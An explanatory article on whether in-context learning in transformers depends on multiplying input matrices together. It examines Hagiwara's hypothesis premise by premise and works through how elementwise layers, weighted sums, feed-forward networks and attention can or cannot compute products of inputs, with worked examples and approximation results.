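# Does in-context learning depend on multiplying input matrices? What elementwise layers, weighted sums and attention can compute

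## In-context learning and the two kinds of multiplication in a network

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to perform a new task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. A neural network is a mathematical function, and its weights are the many numbers that training adjusts until the function gives good outputs on a large body of data. In-context learning became widely known with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020. GPT-3 is a transformer, the network design behind most large language models since, and one open question is which part of that design makes in-context learning possible.

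*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example from language. The prompt reads "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", and the model continues with "dog". Nothing in the prompt mentions translation. With the same weights and a different prompt, the model might make words plural instead.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gave the term "in-context learning" its present use. They typically put between 10 and 100 worked examples in the prompt. On quiz questions from TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. They deliberately left open whether the model learns a task afresh from the prompt or recognises one it met in training. The two are hard to tell apart with French nouns, because a model trained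 on internet text has presumably seen "chien" next to "dog" before.

### A task that a network cannot have memorised

For this reason much of the theory uses an artificial task, linear regression in the prompt. The version of Garg and colleagues goes as follows. Draw a list $w$ of 20 random numbers and keep it hidden. Draw several inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$, each also a list of 20 random numbers, and compute for each one $y_i = w^\top x_i$, which means multiplying matching entries of $w$ and $x_i$ and adding up the results. The prompt consists of the pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_k, y_k)$ and one further input, the query, whose $y$ the network has to predict. The next prompt comes with a new $w$. (Many papers call $w$ a "weight vector". It belongs to the task and changes with every prompt, so it is not a weight of the network.)

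Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, use the same task with noise added to each $y$. They concede that such tasks only approximate natural-language prompts. However, the tasks can test a model's ability to learn from a prompt separately from its ability to write fluent text.

Garg and colleagues trained a small transformer, with 9.5 million weights, on this task and measured its error on a scale where always answering zero gives about 1. Its error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, the textbook method and the best possible one for this task, reaches zero error at 20 examples, because 20 equations determine 20 unknowns. The transformer's accuracy cannot come from memorizing rules. Its training included 32 million different rules, but even the best match among them would leave an error of around 0.2 on a new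 prompt. When the team trained on only 10,000 distinct rules, the best match would leave an error of around 0.5, yet the network did about as well as before. So on this task the trained network works out the rule from the examples, at least for prompts that resemble its training prompts.

To feed such a prompt to a network, one writes it as a matrix, the prompt matrix. With one row per example and the query $u$ in the last row, it is

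$$P = \begin{bmatrix} x_1 & y_1 \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ x_N & y_N \\ u & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The zero marks the place of the missing answer. If each $x$ is a list of 20 numbers, each row has 21 entries.

Papers arrange the examples in different ways. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, transpose the matrix so that each example is a column, and *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) keeps their layout. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, puts a 1 at the start of every row so that the rule can include a constant term. Garg and colleagues give each $x$ and each $y$ a separate row. Zhang and colleagues note that the course of training differs between layouts.

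Language models work on a similar matrix. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers learned in training. Each list is a row of the matrix. The rows of a regression prompt are also called tokens.

### The parts of a network

A transformer consists of a few kinds of layer, repeated many times. *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (Becker-Kahn, 2024) describes them in plain mathematics, and *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (Hagiwara, 2025) gives slightly more general formulas for several of them. Below, $X$ is a layer's input matrix. For the first layer, it is the prompt matrix or something close to it.

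The simplest part is the weighted sum. It multiplies each entry of the input by a weight, adds up the results and possibly adds a constant $b$, called a bias, which training also fixes:

$$b + \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} X_{ij}.$$

Multiplying $X$ by a weight matrix $W$ computes many weighted sums at once. Each entry of $XW$ is a weighted sum of the entries in one row of $X$. Multiplying on the left by a weight matrix $A$, as in $AX$, takes weighted sums down the columns of $X$ and so combines different tokens in fixed proportions.

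An elementwise layer treats every position by itself. The output at row $i$ and column $j$ depends on the input at row $i$ and column $j$ and on nothing else:

$$Z_{ij} = f_{ij}(X_{ij}).$$

The function can be curved or bent. ReLU, $\sigma(x) = \max(0, x)$, is a common choice that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Hagiwara's version allows a different function at each position, but most networks use the same function at every position.

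A feed-forward network, also called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, alternates the two. It takes weighted sums, applies an elementwise function $\sigma$ to the results, and takes weighted sums again. For a single row $x$ this reads

$$m(x) = \sigma(x W_1 + b_1)\, W_2 + b_2.$$

Without $\sigma$, a feed-forward network would reduce to one set of weighted sums. Inside a transformer, the network acts on each row separately, so it cannot combine one example with another. A feed-forward network can also be used on its own, with the entire prompt as one long row, so that its weighted sums include all the examples and the query.

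A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output,

$$X + m(X),$$

so that later layers still have the original numbers to work with. Hagiwara's appendix also lists a multiplicative kind, which multiplies the layer's output by its input. Standard transformers use addition, and "skip connection" without further comment means addition.

Self-attention needs a longer explanation. It starts from three matrices, the queries, keys and values, each of which is the input times a weight matrix: $Q = XW_Q$, $K = XW_K$ and $V = XW_V$. (The "queries" here are unrelated to the query at the end of a regression prompt. Every row has one.) The output is

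$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\rho}\right) V,$$

where $\rho$ is a fixed scaling constant. The product $QK^\top$ contains a score for every pair of rows: multiply matching entries of row $i$ of $Q$ and row $j$ of $K$, and add up. The softmax then takes the scores in each row, raises $e$ to the power of each, and divides by the total. Scores of 2 and 4, for instance, become about 0.12 and 0.88. The results are always positive and sum to one, so that multiplying them by $V$ gives each token an average of the value rows, with most of the emphasis on high-scoring tokens. Papers often call these proportions "attention weights", which is unfortunate, because they change with every prompt, whereas the weights proper sit in $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$.

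Theorists often drop the softmax from attention, which leaves linear self-attention, $(QK^\top)V$ up to scaling. Zhang and colleagues choose it because it is easier to analyse and can still learn linear rules in context. "Linear" here means only that there is no softmax. The output is still a nonlinear function of the prompt, as the example below shows.

A transformer block is an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, each with a skip connection. An attention layer usually has several heads, which run the same computation in parallel with separate weights, and it adds up their outputs. Most transformers also include layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales the numbers in each row to mean zero and standard deviation one. The largest GPT-3 stacks 96 blocks, and the small transformer of Garg and colleagues has 12. Attention is the only part of the stack that carries information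 from one row to another.

### Weight times input, and input times input

Nearly all the arithmetic in a transformer is matrix multiplication. *Reduced Matrix Multiplication* (2026), which aims to reduce this computation, writes all of these multiplications as $Y = AB$. The matrix $A$ comes from the current input, and $B$ is either a weight matrix or another intermediate result. Treating the two cases alike is convenient for that purpose, but they are quite different operations mathematically. You can see this in an example small enough to work out by hand.

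Take a prompt with one example, $x = 1$ and $y = 3$, and the query $u = 2$. If the hidden rule is "multiply by some number", the number is 3 and the answer is 6. The prompt matrix, together with a weight matrix picked at random, is

$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Weight times input gives

$$PW = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 7 \\ 2 & 2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

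Doubling every number in the prompt doubles every number in $PW$, and adding two prompts together adds their outputs. An operation with these two properties is called linear. If the query rises from 2 to 3, the bottom row of $PW$ changes from $(2, 2)$ to $(3, 3)$. The increase, $(1, 1)$, is the first row of $W$, and it would be the same if the example had been $y = 5$ or $y = -40$. Training fixed the effect of the query on the output, and the example has no influence on that effect.

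Multiplying the prompt by itself is another matter:

$$PP^\top = \begin{bmatrix} 10 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Double the prompt and these numbers quadruple. The 2 in the upper right corner comes from $1 \cdot 2 + 3 \cdot 0$, the example's $x$ times the query plus the example's $y$ times the blank. Both factors in each term come from the prompt, and no weight appears anywhere. Multiplying by $P$ once more gives

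$$PP^\top P = \begin{bmatrix} 14 & 30 \\ 10 & 6 \end{bmatrix}.$$

This is what linear self-attention computes when its three weight matrices are all the identity matrix and the scaling constant is 1. The bottom right entry, which was zero in the prompt to stand for the missing answer, is now 6, the correct prediction. It is the product $x \cdot u \cdot y = 1 \cdot 2 \cdot 3$. Raising the query from 2 to 3 raises the entry by 3, to 9. If the example had $y = 5$ instead, the same change would raise the entry by 5. The effect of changing the query now depends on the example, as it should, because the example defines the rule.

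The corner entry is 6 partly because the numbers were convenient. With the example $x = 2$, $y = 6$, which follows the same rule, the entry would be $2 \cdot 2 \cdot 6 = 24$, but the correct answer would still be 6. Products of inputs are part of the solution here, but they are not enough to get the scale right.

Chip designers run into the same distinction as a practical nuisance. Some energy-saving chips store a weight matrix permanently in their memory cells and stream the input past it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Digital SRAM-Based Compute-In-Memory Macro for Weight-Stationary Dynamic Matrix Multiplication*, call this static multiplication. Attention scores do not fit the scheme, because $Q$ and $K$ are both new for every input and the chip would have to keep rewriting its memory. They call this dynamic multiplication. Their way around it is to work out $W_Q W_K^\top$ in advance,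 store that, and compute the scores as

$$QK^\top = X \,(W_Q W_K^\top)\, X^\top.$$

After the regrouping, the chip stores a matrix that stays constant, but it must still multiply inputs together because $X$ appears on both sides of that matrix. Older circuits of this type accept only one input at a time, so Yu and colleagues had to build one that accepts two.

Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1*, make a similar division, working from the philosophy of science. They observe that a matrix computed from the prompt can play the same role in a formula as a weight matrix. In $QK^\top$, for example, $K^\top$ acts on $Q$ as a weight matrix would, but its entries are computed from the prompt. They describe this as the outputs of some small networks becoming the weights of others. The number of these prompt-made parameters grows in proportion to the length of the prompt,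 while the number of trained ones stays constant. They suggest that in-context learning may depend at least in part on this, though they offer it as an interpretation and ran no experiment to test it. They also point out that networks that generate weights for other networks existed before the transformer.

Hagiwara (2025) suggests more specifically that multiplying two matrices that both come from the input may be a basic operation for in-context learning, and that attention provides this operation while older kinds of layer do not. Which components of a network can perform this second kind of multiplication, and does in-context learning depend on it?

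## The argument, premise by premise

Hagiwara makes his suggestion in a few sentences near the end of the appendix to his March 2025 paper, and more briefly in the introduction. The main text proposes extended linear self-attention (ELSA), a variant of attention that can compute more kinds of matrix product than the plain version. The appendix works out which operations a network needs to solve a system of linear equations and ends with three remarks. In one, Hagiwara points out that two standard parts of a network cannot multiply two input matrices, that networks used both parts before transformers existed, and that matrix multiplication plays a key role in transformers. He then writes, "These facts may imply that matrix multiplication may be important for in-context learning."

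This is clearly a hypothesis, since "may" appears twice in the sentence. He must be using "matrix multiplication" to mean multiplying inputs by each other, because every network multiplies inputs by weights.

### The two older parts

One of the two parts is what Hagiwara calls a "network component". It turns an input matrix $X$ into a matrix $Z$ of the same size:

$$Z = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\{ V_k \odot \sigma(W_k \odot X + B_k) + C_k \right\}.$$

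The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplying entries in matching positions, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and $V_k$, $W_k$, $B_k$ and $C_k$ are matrices of weights. Written out for a single position, the formula is

$$Z[i,j] = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\{ V_k[i,j]\,\sigma\big(W_k[i,j]\,X[i,j] + B_k[i,j]\big) + C_k[i,j] \right\}.$$

Only one entry of the input, $X[i,j]$, appears on the right-hand side, so the network component is an elementwise layer. Its function at each position is a sum of $K$ stretched and shifted copies of $\sigma$. Hagiwara mostly uses it for simple operations. With ReLU, $x = \sigma(x) - \sigma(-x)$, so two terms are enough to pass a number through unchanged, and slight variations scale the number, add a constant to it or replace it with a constant. The layer can also set everything outside a chosen block of the matrix to zero, which he calls masking.

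The other part is the "weighted sum operation". Every output entry gets its own weight matrix and its own constant:

$$P[s,t] = \mathrm{SUM}(W_{s,t} \odot A) + b_{s,t},$$

where $A$ is the input and SUM adds up all the entries of a matrix. Each output can therefore draw on the whole input. If $W_{s,t}$ contains a single 1 and is zero elsewhere, the operation copies one entry of $A$ to a new place.

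Neither part has much chance of multiplying two inputs by itself. An elementwise layer never sees two entries at once, and a weighted sum sees all of them but can only add them up in fixed proportions. However, Hagiwara also writes down a version with the weighted sum inside the nonlinear function:

$$Z[i,j] = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\{ V_k[i,j]\,\sigma\big(\mathrm{SUM}(W_{k,i,j} \odot X) + B_k[i,j]\big) + C_k[i,j] \right\}.$$

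This is an ordinary feed-forward network with one hidden layer (the values that $\sigma$ produces), and it takes the entire prompt matrix as input. Such a network can do much more than either of its parts alone, so it matters whether "cannot multiply" applies to the parts or to the combination. Hagiwara's remark mentions only the two parts. But the claim has to cover the combination for the argument to apply to real networks, because the networks that came before transformers used the two parts together.

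### Gaussian elimination from network parts

The remark grew out of an exercise. Linear regression amounts to solving a system of linear equations, so a network that can solve such systems can learn a linear rule from its prompt. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, had already shown how to set a transformer's weights by hand so that it works towards the solution one example at a time. Their design uses four operations: copying numbers from one token to another, weighted sums, multiplication and division. Attention does the copying, the feed-forward layers multiply (approximately), and layer normalisation divides.

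Hagiwara assigned the jobs differently. He used matrix multiplication for the products and an elementwise layer for the divisions. He also chose a different method, Gaussian elimination, which many people learn at school. It removes one unknown after another until a single one is left, and then works backwards. A small example is

$$2x + y = 5, \qquad 4x + 3y = 11.$$

As a regression prompt, the two equations are two examples, with inputs $(2, 1)$ and $(4, 3)$ and outputs 5 and 11. The unknowns $x$ and $y$ make up the hidden list $w$.

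By hand, you would subtract twice the first equation from the second, which removes $x$ and leaves $y = 1$. Putting this back into the first equation gives $2x = 4$, so $x = 2$. Broken down into single operations, roughly in Hagiwara's order, the calculation looks like this:

| Purpose | Calculation | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal of the leading 2 | $1/2 = 0.5$ | Division |
| How often to subtract equation 1 | $4 \cdot 0.5 = 2$ | Product of inputs |
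| New $x$ coefficient in equation 2 | $4 - 2 \cdot 2 = 0$ | Product of inputs |
| New $y$ coefficient in equation 2 | $3 - 2 \cdot 1 = 1$ | Product of inputs |
| New right-hand side of equation 2 | $11 - 2 \cdot 5 = 1$ | Product of inputs |
| Reciprocal of the new $y$ coefficient | $1/1 = 1$ | Division |
| Value of $y$ | $1 \cdot 1 = 1$ | Product of inputs |
| Equation 1 with $y$ filled in | $5 - 1 \cdot 1 = 4$ | Product of inputs |
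| Reciprocal of the leading 2, again | $1/2 = 0.5$ | Division |
| Value of $x$ | $4 \cdot 0.5 = 2$ | Product of inputs |

That makes three divisions and seven products of inputs. The subtractions need no special part, since a weighted sum can subtract.

In Hagiwara's construction, a single matrix multiplication carries out the three calculations that update the second equation:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -2 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 & 5 \\ 4 & 3 & 11 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 & 5 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

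(He adds a row of zeros at the bottom to make the system's matrix square, which changes nothing.) The matrix on the left can't be a weight matrix fixed in training, because its $-2$ comes from the 4 and the 2 in the prompt. If the second equation had started with $6x$, the entry would have been $-3$.

The divisions are easier for the older parts. A reciprocal depends on only one number, so an elementwise layer can approximate it with a chain of straight segments made from ReLUs. Hagiwara approximates $1/x^2$, which has the same value for $x$ and $-x$, and then multiplies by $x$ to get $1/x$. Each division therefore uses one more product of inputs than the table shows, though a chain of segments could avoid this by approximating $1/x$ directly. The approximation fails near zero, where the true value grows without limit and the chain stays flat. Hagiwara accepts this, arguing that a computer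 can't divide properly by such small numbers either. He also never swaps two equations, as the schoolbook method does when a leading coefficient is zero. This isn't a problem in his intended application, ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients), because with a positive penalty the leading coefficients are never zero.

Elementwise layers could handle the reciprocals, the masking and the added constants, but Hagiwara needed matrix multiplication to multiply two numbers from the prompt together. The exercise covers only one algorithm, written in one way. The appendix also assumes that matrix multiplication is available, rather than using attention to perform it.

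### The premises

With its unstated step filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. Elementwise layers and weighted sums cannot multiply two matrices that both come from the input.
2. Attention can.
3. Elementwise layers and weighted sums are older than transformers, and earlier designs such as convolutional and residual networks did not multiply two input matrices.
4. Strong in-context learning came with transformers.

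Therefore, multiplying input matrices may be important for in-context learning.

A convolutional network slides a small set of weights along an image or text and takes a weighted sum at each position. Residual networks add skip connections.

The argument depends mostly on Premise 1, which Hagiwara states without proof. He presumably means exact multiplication, since he notes that Akyürek and colleagues multiplied numbers with the help of an elementwise nonlinear function, which would contradict the premise if approximate products counted. But his own construction uses approximate division. If an approximate reciprocal is good enough for solving equations, it is hard to see why an approximate product would not be. The premise could then be true algebraically but of little use for judging what networks can do in practice, where the size of the error and the difficulty of reducing it matter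 more.

The claim about attention is the safest of the four. Linear self-attention multiplies three matrices computed from the prompt, but it cannot output every product in isolation, a limitation ELSA is meant to address. Hagiwara thinks attention has the right kind of operation, but argues in the paper's main text that the multiplication in ordinary attention is too restrictive for in-context learning in general.

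Premise 3 is historical. Weighted sums and elementwise functions are certainly older than the transformer, which dates from 2017. The other half of the premise holds for plain convolutional and residual networks, but not for every older design.

Premise 4 does not appear in the remark, but the argument depends on it. If convolutional networks had learned from examples in a prompt as well as transformers do, there would be no difference for matrix multiplication to explain. The evidence for this premise is again historical, mainly that in-context learning became widely known with GPT-3.

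Hagiwara chose all the weights by hand and did not test any of this by training a network. For a related construction in the main text, which solves ridge regression with attention, he checked the matrix calculations by computer, but he writes that it is unclear whether training would produce such weights. He also found Gaussian elimination hard to arrange as a stack of identical layers, and he considers gradient descent, which repeats one simple update, a more natural fit for a transformer. A hand-built network can show that products of inputs are enough for some algorithm, but not that every algorithm for the task needs them, that they are the most efficient way to do it, or that trained models use them.

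### From a difference in parts to a difference in ability

The argument is that products of inputs may be responsible for in-context learning, because transformers have both and the older networks have neither. John Stuart Mill described this form of reasoning in 1843 and called it the method of difference. It is valid only if the two cases are alike in every other relevant respect. For example, an agronomist who fertilises only one of two fields can attribute a difference in harvest to the fertiliser only if the fields had the same soil, seed and rain.

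GPT-3 and a convolutional network for recognising images differ in many ways. GPT-3 is larger, it learned from text, and it was trained to predict the next token. Any of these differences might help explain why GPT-3 learns from examples in a prompt and the convolutional network does not.

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?*, studied one such confusion, between the advantages of pre-training and those of the transformer design. Pre-training means training a model on a large body of general text before training it on any particular task. The two sets of advantages were hard to separate because, by 2021, almost every recent pre-trained language model was a transformer. Tay and colleagues replaced a transformer's self-attention with convolutions, pre-trained both versions on the same web text, and then trained both further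 on individual tasks. The convolutional models did better on six of seven classification tasks. On an eighth task, translating sentences with unfamiliar combinations of words into logical formulas, they scored 76.9% against the transformer's 77.5%. Pre-training helped both designs by similar amounts overall.

This is not a direct test of Hagiwara's hypothesis. The further training changed the models' weights, so the tasks did not measure in-context learning. The convolutional models also still multiplied inputs, both in their gates, which multiply two quantities computed from the same token, and in the attention that connects the part that reads the text with the part that writes the answer. But the results show how easily one can mistake an effect of training for an effect of design. A fair test would give the same training to two networks that differ only in whether they can multiply inputs.

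Even this comparison is hard to set up, because removing attention from a transformer removes both products of inputs and the only route by which information moves between tokens. A convolution can only partly replace that route. In the standard convolutional models of Tay and colleagues, each layer combines at most seven neighbouring tokens, and they list the lack of access to the whole input among the drawbacks of convolutions. If a network without attention fails to learn from its prompt, the reason may be that information from the examples never reaches the query.

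The construction of Akyürek and colleagues shows that the distinction is real. Attention in their transformer copies numbers from one token to another according to position alone, for example from each token to the next. Fixed mixing, in which the proportions do not depend on the prompt, could do the same job. The multiplication happens in the feed-forward layers, which are built from the two parts that, according to Hagiwara's premise, cannot multiply. Akyürek and colleagues prove only that such weights exist, and a trained transformer may well work differently. But their transformer still performs regression from examples in the prompt, and it needs attention only for copying.

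## Can elementwise layers and weighted sums multiply two inputs?

If Hagiwara's premise concerns only exact products, the feed-forward layers of Akyürek and colleagues do not contradict it, because they use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, to multiply approximately. How much the premise rules out then depends on how accurate an approximate product can be and how large a network it requires.

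To study whether a network can multiply matrices, it is enough to ask whether it can multiply two numbers. Suppose that $u$ and $v$ are entries of the prompt matrix and the network has to output $uv$. Every entry of a matrix product is a sum of such products, so a network that can multiply numbers can also multiply matrices if it is large enough. Conversely, a network that can multiply any two matrices can multiply two numbers, because all the other entries can be set to zero.

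### Each part alone

An elementwise layer can't multiply two input entries $u$ and $v$, because each of its outputs depends on only one entry. If that entry is $u$, the output stays the same when $v$ rises from 1 to 2, but $uv$ doubles. Adding more elementwise layers doesn't help, since the output at each position still depends only on the input entry at that position.

A weighted sum has access to both numbers. With the rest of the prompt held fixed, it has the form

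$$S(u,v) = \alpha u + \beta v + b.$$

If $b$ is zero, doubling both inputs doubles the result, whereas a product quadruples. To cover the case with a constant, compare four inputs:

$$S(1,1) + S(0,0) = S(1,0) + S(0,1).$$

For a weighted sum, both sides equal $\alpha + \beta + 2b$, whatever the weights are. For the product, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. A chain of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so it can't multiply the two inputs either.

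The same comparison also excludes an elementwise layer followed by a weighted sum. Such a network computes $F(u,v) = f(u) + g(v)$, where $f$ and $g$ can be as curved as you like, and the equation still holds. In fact, $F$ cannot even come close to the product. Let $u$ and $v$ range from $-M$ to $M$. At the corners of this range,

$$F(M,M) + F(-M,-M) = F(M,-M) + F(-M,M).$$

The true product is $M^2$ at both corners on the left and $-M^2$ at both corners on the right. If $F$ were off by less than $M^2$ at every corner, the left side would be positive and the right side negative, which is impossible. So the largest error is at least $M^2$, which is no better than always outputting zero. Hagiwara's claim therefore holds even for rough approximations when the two parts are used separately or in this order.

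### Exact products in a feed-forward network

A feed-forward network begins with a weighted sum, which mixes $u$ and $v$ before the elementwise function acts on them, so comparing four inputs is no longer enough to tell whether the network can multiply them. But the common elementwise functions ReLU, GELU and tanh (which maps every number to between $-1$ and 1) have another limitation, because they never return a number larger in size than the one they receive.

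If we multiply every input by a factor $s$, the weighted sums in the first layer are at most $A_1 + B_1 s$ in size, where $A_1$ and $B_1$ depend on the weights and the original inputs but not on $s$. The elementwise function cannot make these numbers larger. The next layer takes weighted sums of them, which gives a bound of the same form with new constants. After any finite number of layers, the output is therefore at most $A + Bs$ in size. Skip connections only add earlier values, so the bound keeps the same form.

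The product grows to $s^2 uv$. Even with $A = B = 1{,}000$, the product for $u = v = 1$ exceeds the bound at $s = 1{,}001$. So no finite stack of these layers equals $uv$ on all inputs, and its error grows without limit as the inputs grow.

Even on a limited range, such as inputs between $-1$ and 1, a ReLU network cannot multiply exactly, because its output is made up of finitely many flat pieces. If $u$ and $v$ are both set to $x$, the graph of the output is a chain of straight segments, but the correct product is $x^2$, whose graph has no straight segments.

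In *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them*, Jayakumar, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) prove a related theorem about network designs. If each weighted sum is replaced by a layer that also multiplies pairs of inputs, the new networks can represent every function that ReLU networks can, and some that they cannot, again including $x^2$. The printed proof assumes that every ReLU network has a kink somewhere. This is not quite true, because kinks can cancel; for example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is simply $x$. The argument from straight segments fixes the proof. The researchers attach little importance to the theorem itself, noting that any sufficiently exotic elementwise function would also let networks represent more functions. They care more that the added functions include basic operations such as gating and similarity scores.

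GELU and tanh are curved, so they need a separate argument. Both are analytic, so their values on any small interval determine their values everywhere. If a GELU or tanh network matched $uv$ on a small square of inputs, it would match $uv$ everywhere, which the growth argument rules out.

### Multiplication by squaring

An old identity gets around the difficulty:

$$uv = \frac{(u+v)^2 - (u-v)^2}{4}.$$

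For 2 and 3, this gives $(25 - 1)/4 = 6$. People once used this identity to multiply large numbers with printed tables of quarter squares. Weighted sums can compute $u+v$ and $u-v$ and do the final subtraction. The only other step, squaring, takes a single number, so an elementwise layer can do it.

If the elementwise function can be used to square exactly, the product is exact too. *A theoretical analysis on the resolution of parametric PDEs via Neural Networks* (Romera and Bárcena-Pétisco, 2025) gives the example of the squared ReLU, $\varrho(t) = \max(0,t)^2$, for which $\varrho(t) + \varrho(-t) = t^2$. A weighted sum of two such terms for $u+v$ and two for $u-v$ equals $uv$ for all inputs. The growth argument does not apply because the squared ReLU grows faster than its input.

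Logarithms also allow exact multiplication, at least of positive numbers, since $e^{\ln u + \ln v} = uv$. *A Differentiable Transition Between Additive and Multiplicative Neurons* (2016) uses networks of this kind to compute polynomials. So Hagiwara's premise, applied to whole feed-forward networks, is true for ReLU, GELU and tanh but false if it covers every elementwise function.

With plain ReLU, the squares are approximate. Hagiwara approximated $1/x^2$ with a chain of straight segments, and the same technique works better for $x^2$, which stays bounded on any finite interval. For inputs between $-M$ and $M$, using $n$ equal segments for each of the two squares gives a product with an error of at most $M^2/n^2$. If the inputs lie between $-10$ and 10, 100 segments per square keep the error to at most 0.01. This takes about 200 ReLUs in a single hidden layer, and the network uses only the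 two parts in Hagiwara's remark.

He presumably knows this, since the introduction to his paper mentions the universal approximation property of feed-forward networks. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range, including the product of two numbers, as closely as one likes. But the property alone does not determine how large the network has to be.

### Four units per product

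With a smooth elementwise function, the network can be tiny. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, proved that a single hidden layer of four units can approximate a product to any accuracy. A unit here is one weighted sum followed by the elementwise function $s$. With a scaling factor $k$ written out, their formula is

$$uv \approx \frac{s(k(u+v)) + s(-k(u+v)) - s(k(u-v)) - s(-k(u-v))}{4k^2\, s''(0)},$$

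where $s''(0)$ is the second derivative of $s$ at zero, a measure of how strongly the function curves there.

To see why it works, take a number $t$ close to zero. A smooth function is then nearly a parabola:

$$s(t) \approx s(0) + s'(0)\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}s''(0)\,t^2.$$

Adding $s(-t)$ cancels the middle term and leaves $2s(0) + s''(0)t^2$. The formula computes this sum for $t = k(u+v)$ and for $t = k(u-v)$. Subtracting the second result from the first removes the constants and leaves $4k^2s''(0)uv$. A small $k$ keeps $t$ close to zero, where the parabola fits $s$ closely.

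GELU is $t\,\Phi(t)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal random number lies below $t$. Its second derivative at zero is about 0.798. For $u = 2$, $v = 3$ and $k = 0.1$, the first two units receive 0.5 and $-0.5$, and their outputs, 0.3457 and $-0.1543$, add up to 0.1915. The other two receive $-0.1$ and 0.1, and their outputs add up to 0.0080. Dividing the difference, 0.1835, by $4 \cdot 0.01 \cdot 0.798 = 0.0319$ gives about 5.75, 4% below the true product of 6.

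With larger inputs, the same four units go badly wrong:

| Inputs | True product | Output with $k = 0.1$ | Output with $k = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 6 | 5.75 | 5.997 |
| 20 and 30 | 600 | 135 | 575 |
| 200 and 300 | 60,000 | 1,253 | 13,527 |

For 20 and 30 with $k = 0.1$, the first two units receive 5 and $-5$. GELU is almost identical to ReLU at those values, so it has too little curvature to approximate a parabola. For larger positive inputs, the formula returns about 6.3 times the smaller input, so making both inputs ten times larger makes the output only about ten times larger, while the true product grows a hundredfold.

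Reducing $k$ to 0.01 extends the range by a factor of ten but makes the network more sensitive to errors, because the last step divides by $k^2$. An error of 0.0001 in one unit's output shifts the result by about 0.003 when $k = 0.1$ and by about 0.3 when $k = 0.01$. Lin and colleagues note that ordinary training cannot reach arbitrarily large weights, but they consider the approximation already reasonably good at about $k = 0.1$.

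The formula needs an activation function that is curved around the point where it is applied. Tanh has no curvature at zero, so it requires adding a constant to its input to shift it to a point where the function curves. ReLU is straight on both sides of its kink, so the four-unit formula doesn't become accurate for any $k$.

Lin and colleagues conclude from the theorem that, for any polynomial, a network of fixed size can approximate it to any accuracy. The network needs slightly more than four units per multiplication, because some units must carry numbers unchanged to later layers. Making $k$ smaller improves the accuracy without adding units. They also prove that a network with a single hidden layer needs at least $2^n$ units to multiply $n$ numbers. For 20 numbers, that is 1,048,576 units, while a network that multiplies two numbers at a time needs 76 plus the carrying units.

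Inputs that can only be 0 or 1 are easier still. Their product is 1 only if all of them are 1, so the sum already determines it, and Lin and colleagues need just one unit. For two such inputs, ReLU gives the exact answer, $\mathrm{ReLU}(u+v-1) = uv$. If only $u$ is 0 or 1 and $v$ is any number between $-M$ and $M$, two ReLUs suffice:

$$uv = \mathrm{ReLU}(v - M(1-u)) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-v - M(1-u)).$$

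A ReLU network can multiply a number by an input that is either 0 or 1 exactly, as long as the number stays within a known range. The proofs that no ReLU network can multiply two inputs exactly apply only when both inputs vary continuously.

### What depth does for ReLU

A single hidden layer of ReLUs needs ten times as many units for each hundredfold improvement in accuracy, but a deep network does much better. In *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, Yarotsky (2016) found a way to square numbers between 0 and 1 where each additional layer cuts the maximum error to a quarter of its previous value.

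His construction uses a "tooth" function $g$, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 on the second:

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } x < 1/2, \\ 2(1-x) & \text{if } x \ge 1/2. \end{cases}$$

Three ReLUs can compute it. Applying $g$ to its own output gives two teeth, applying it again gives four, and so on. With $g_s$ for the result after $s$ applications, Yarotsky's approximation of the square is

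$$x^2 \approx x - \frac{g_1(x)}{4} - \frac{g_2(x)}{16} - \dots - \frac{g_m(x)}{4^m}.$$

For $x = 0.3$, whose square is 0.09, the steps are:

| Step $s$ | $g_s(0.3)$ | Approximation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.09375 | 0.00375 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.090625 | 0.000625 |

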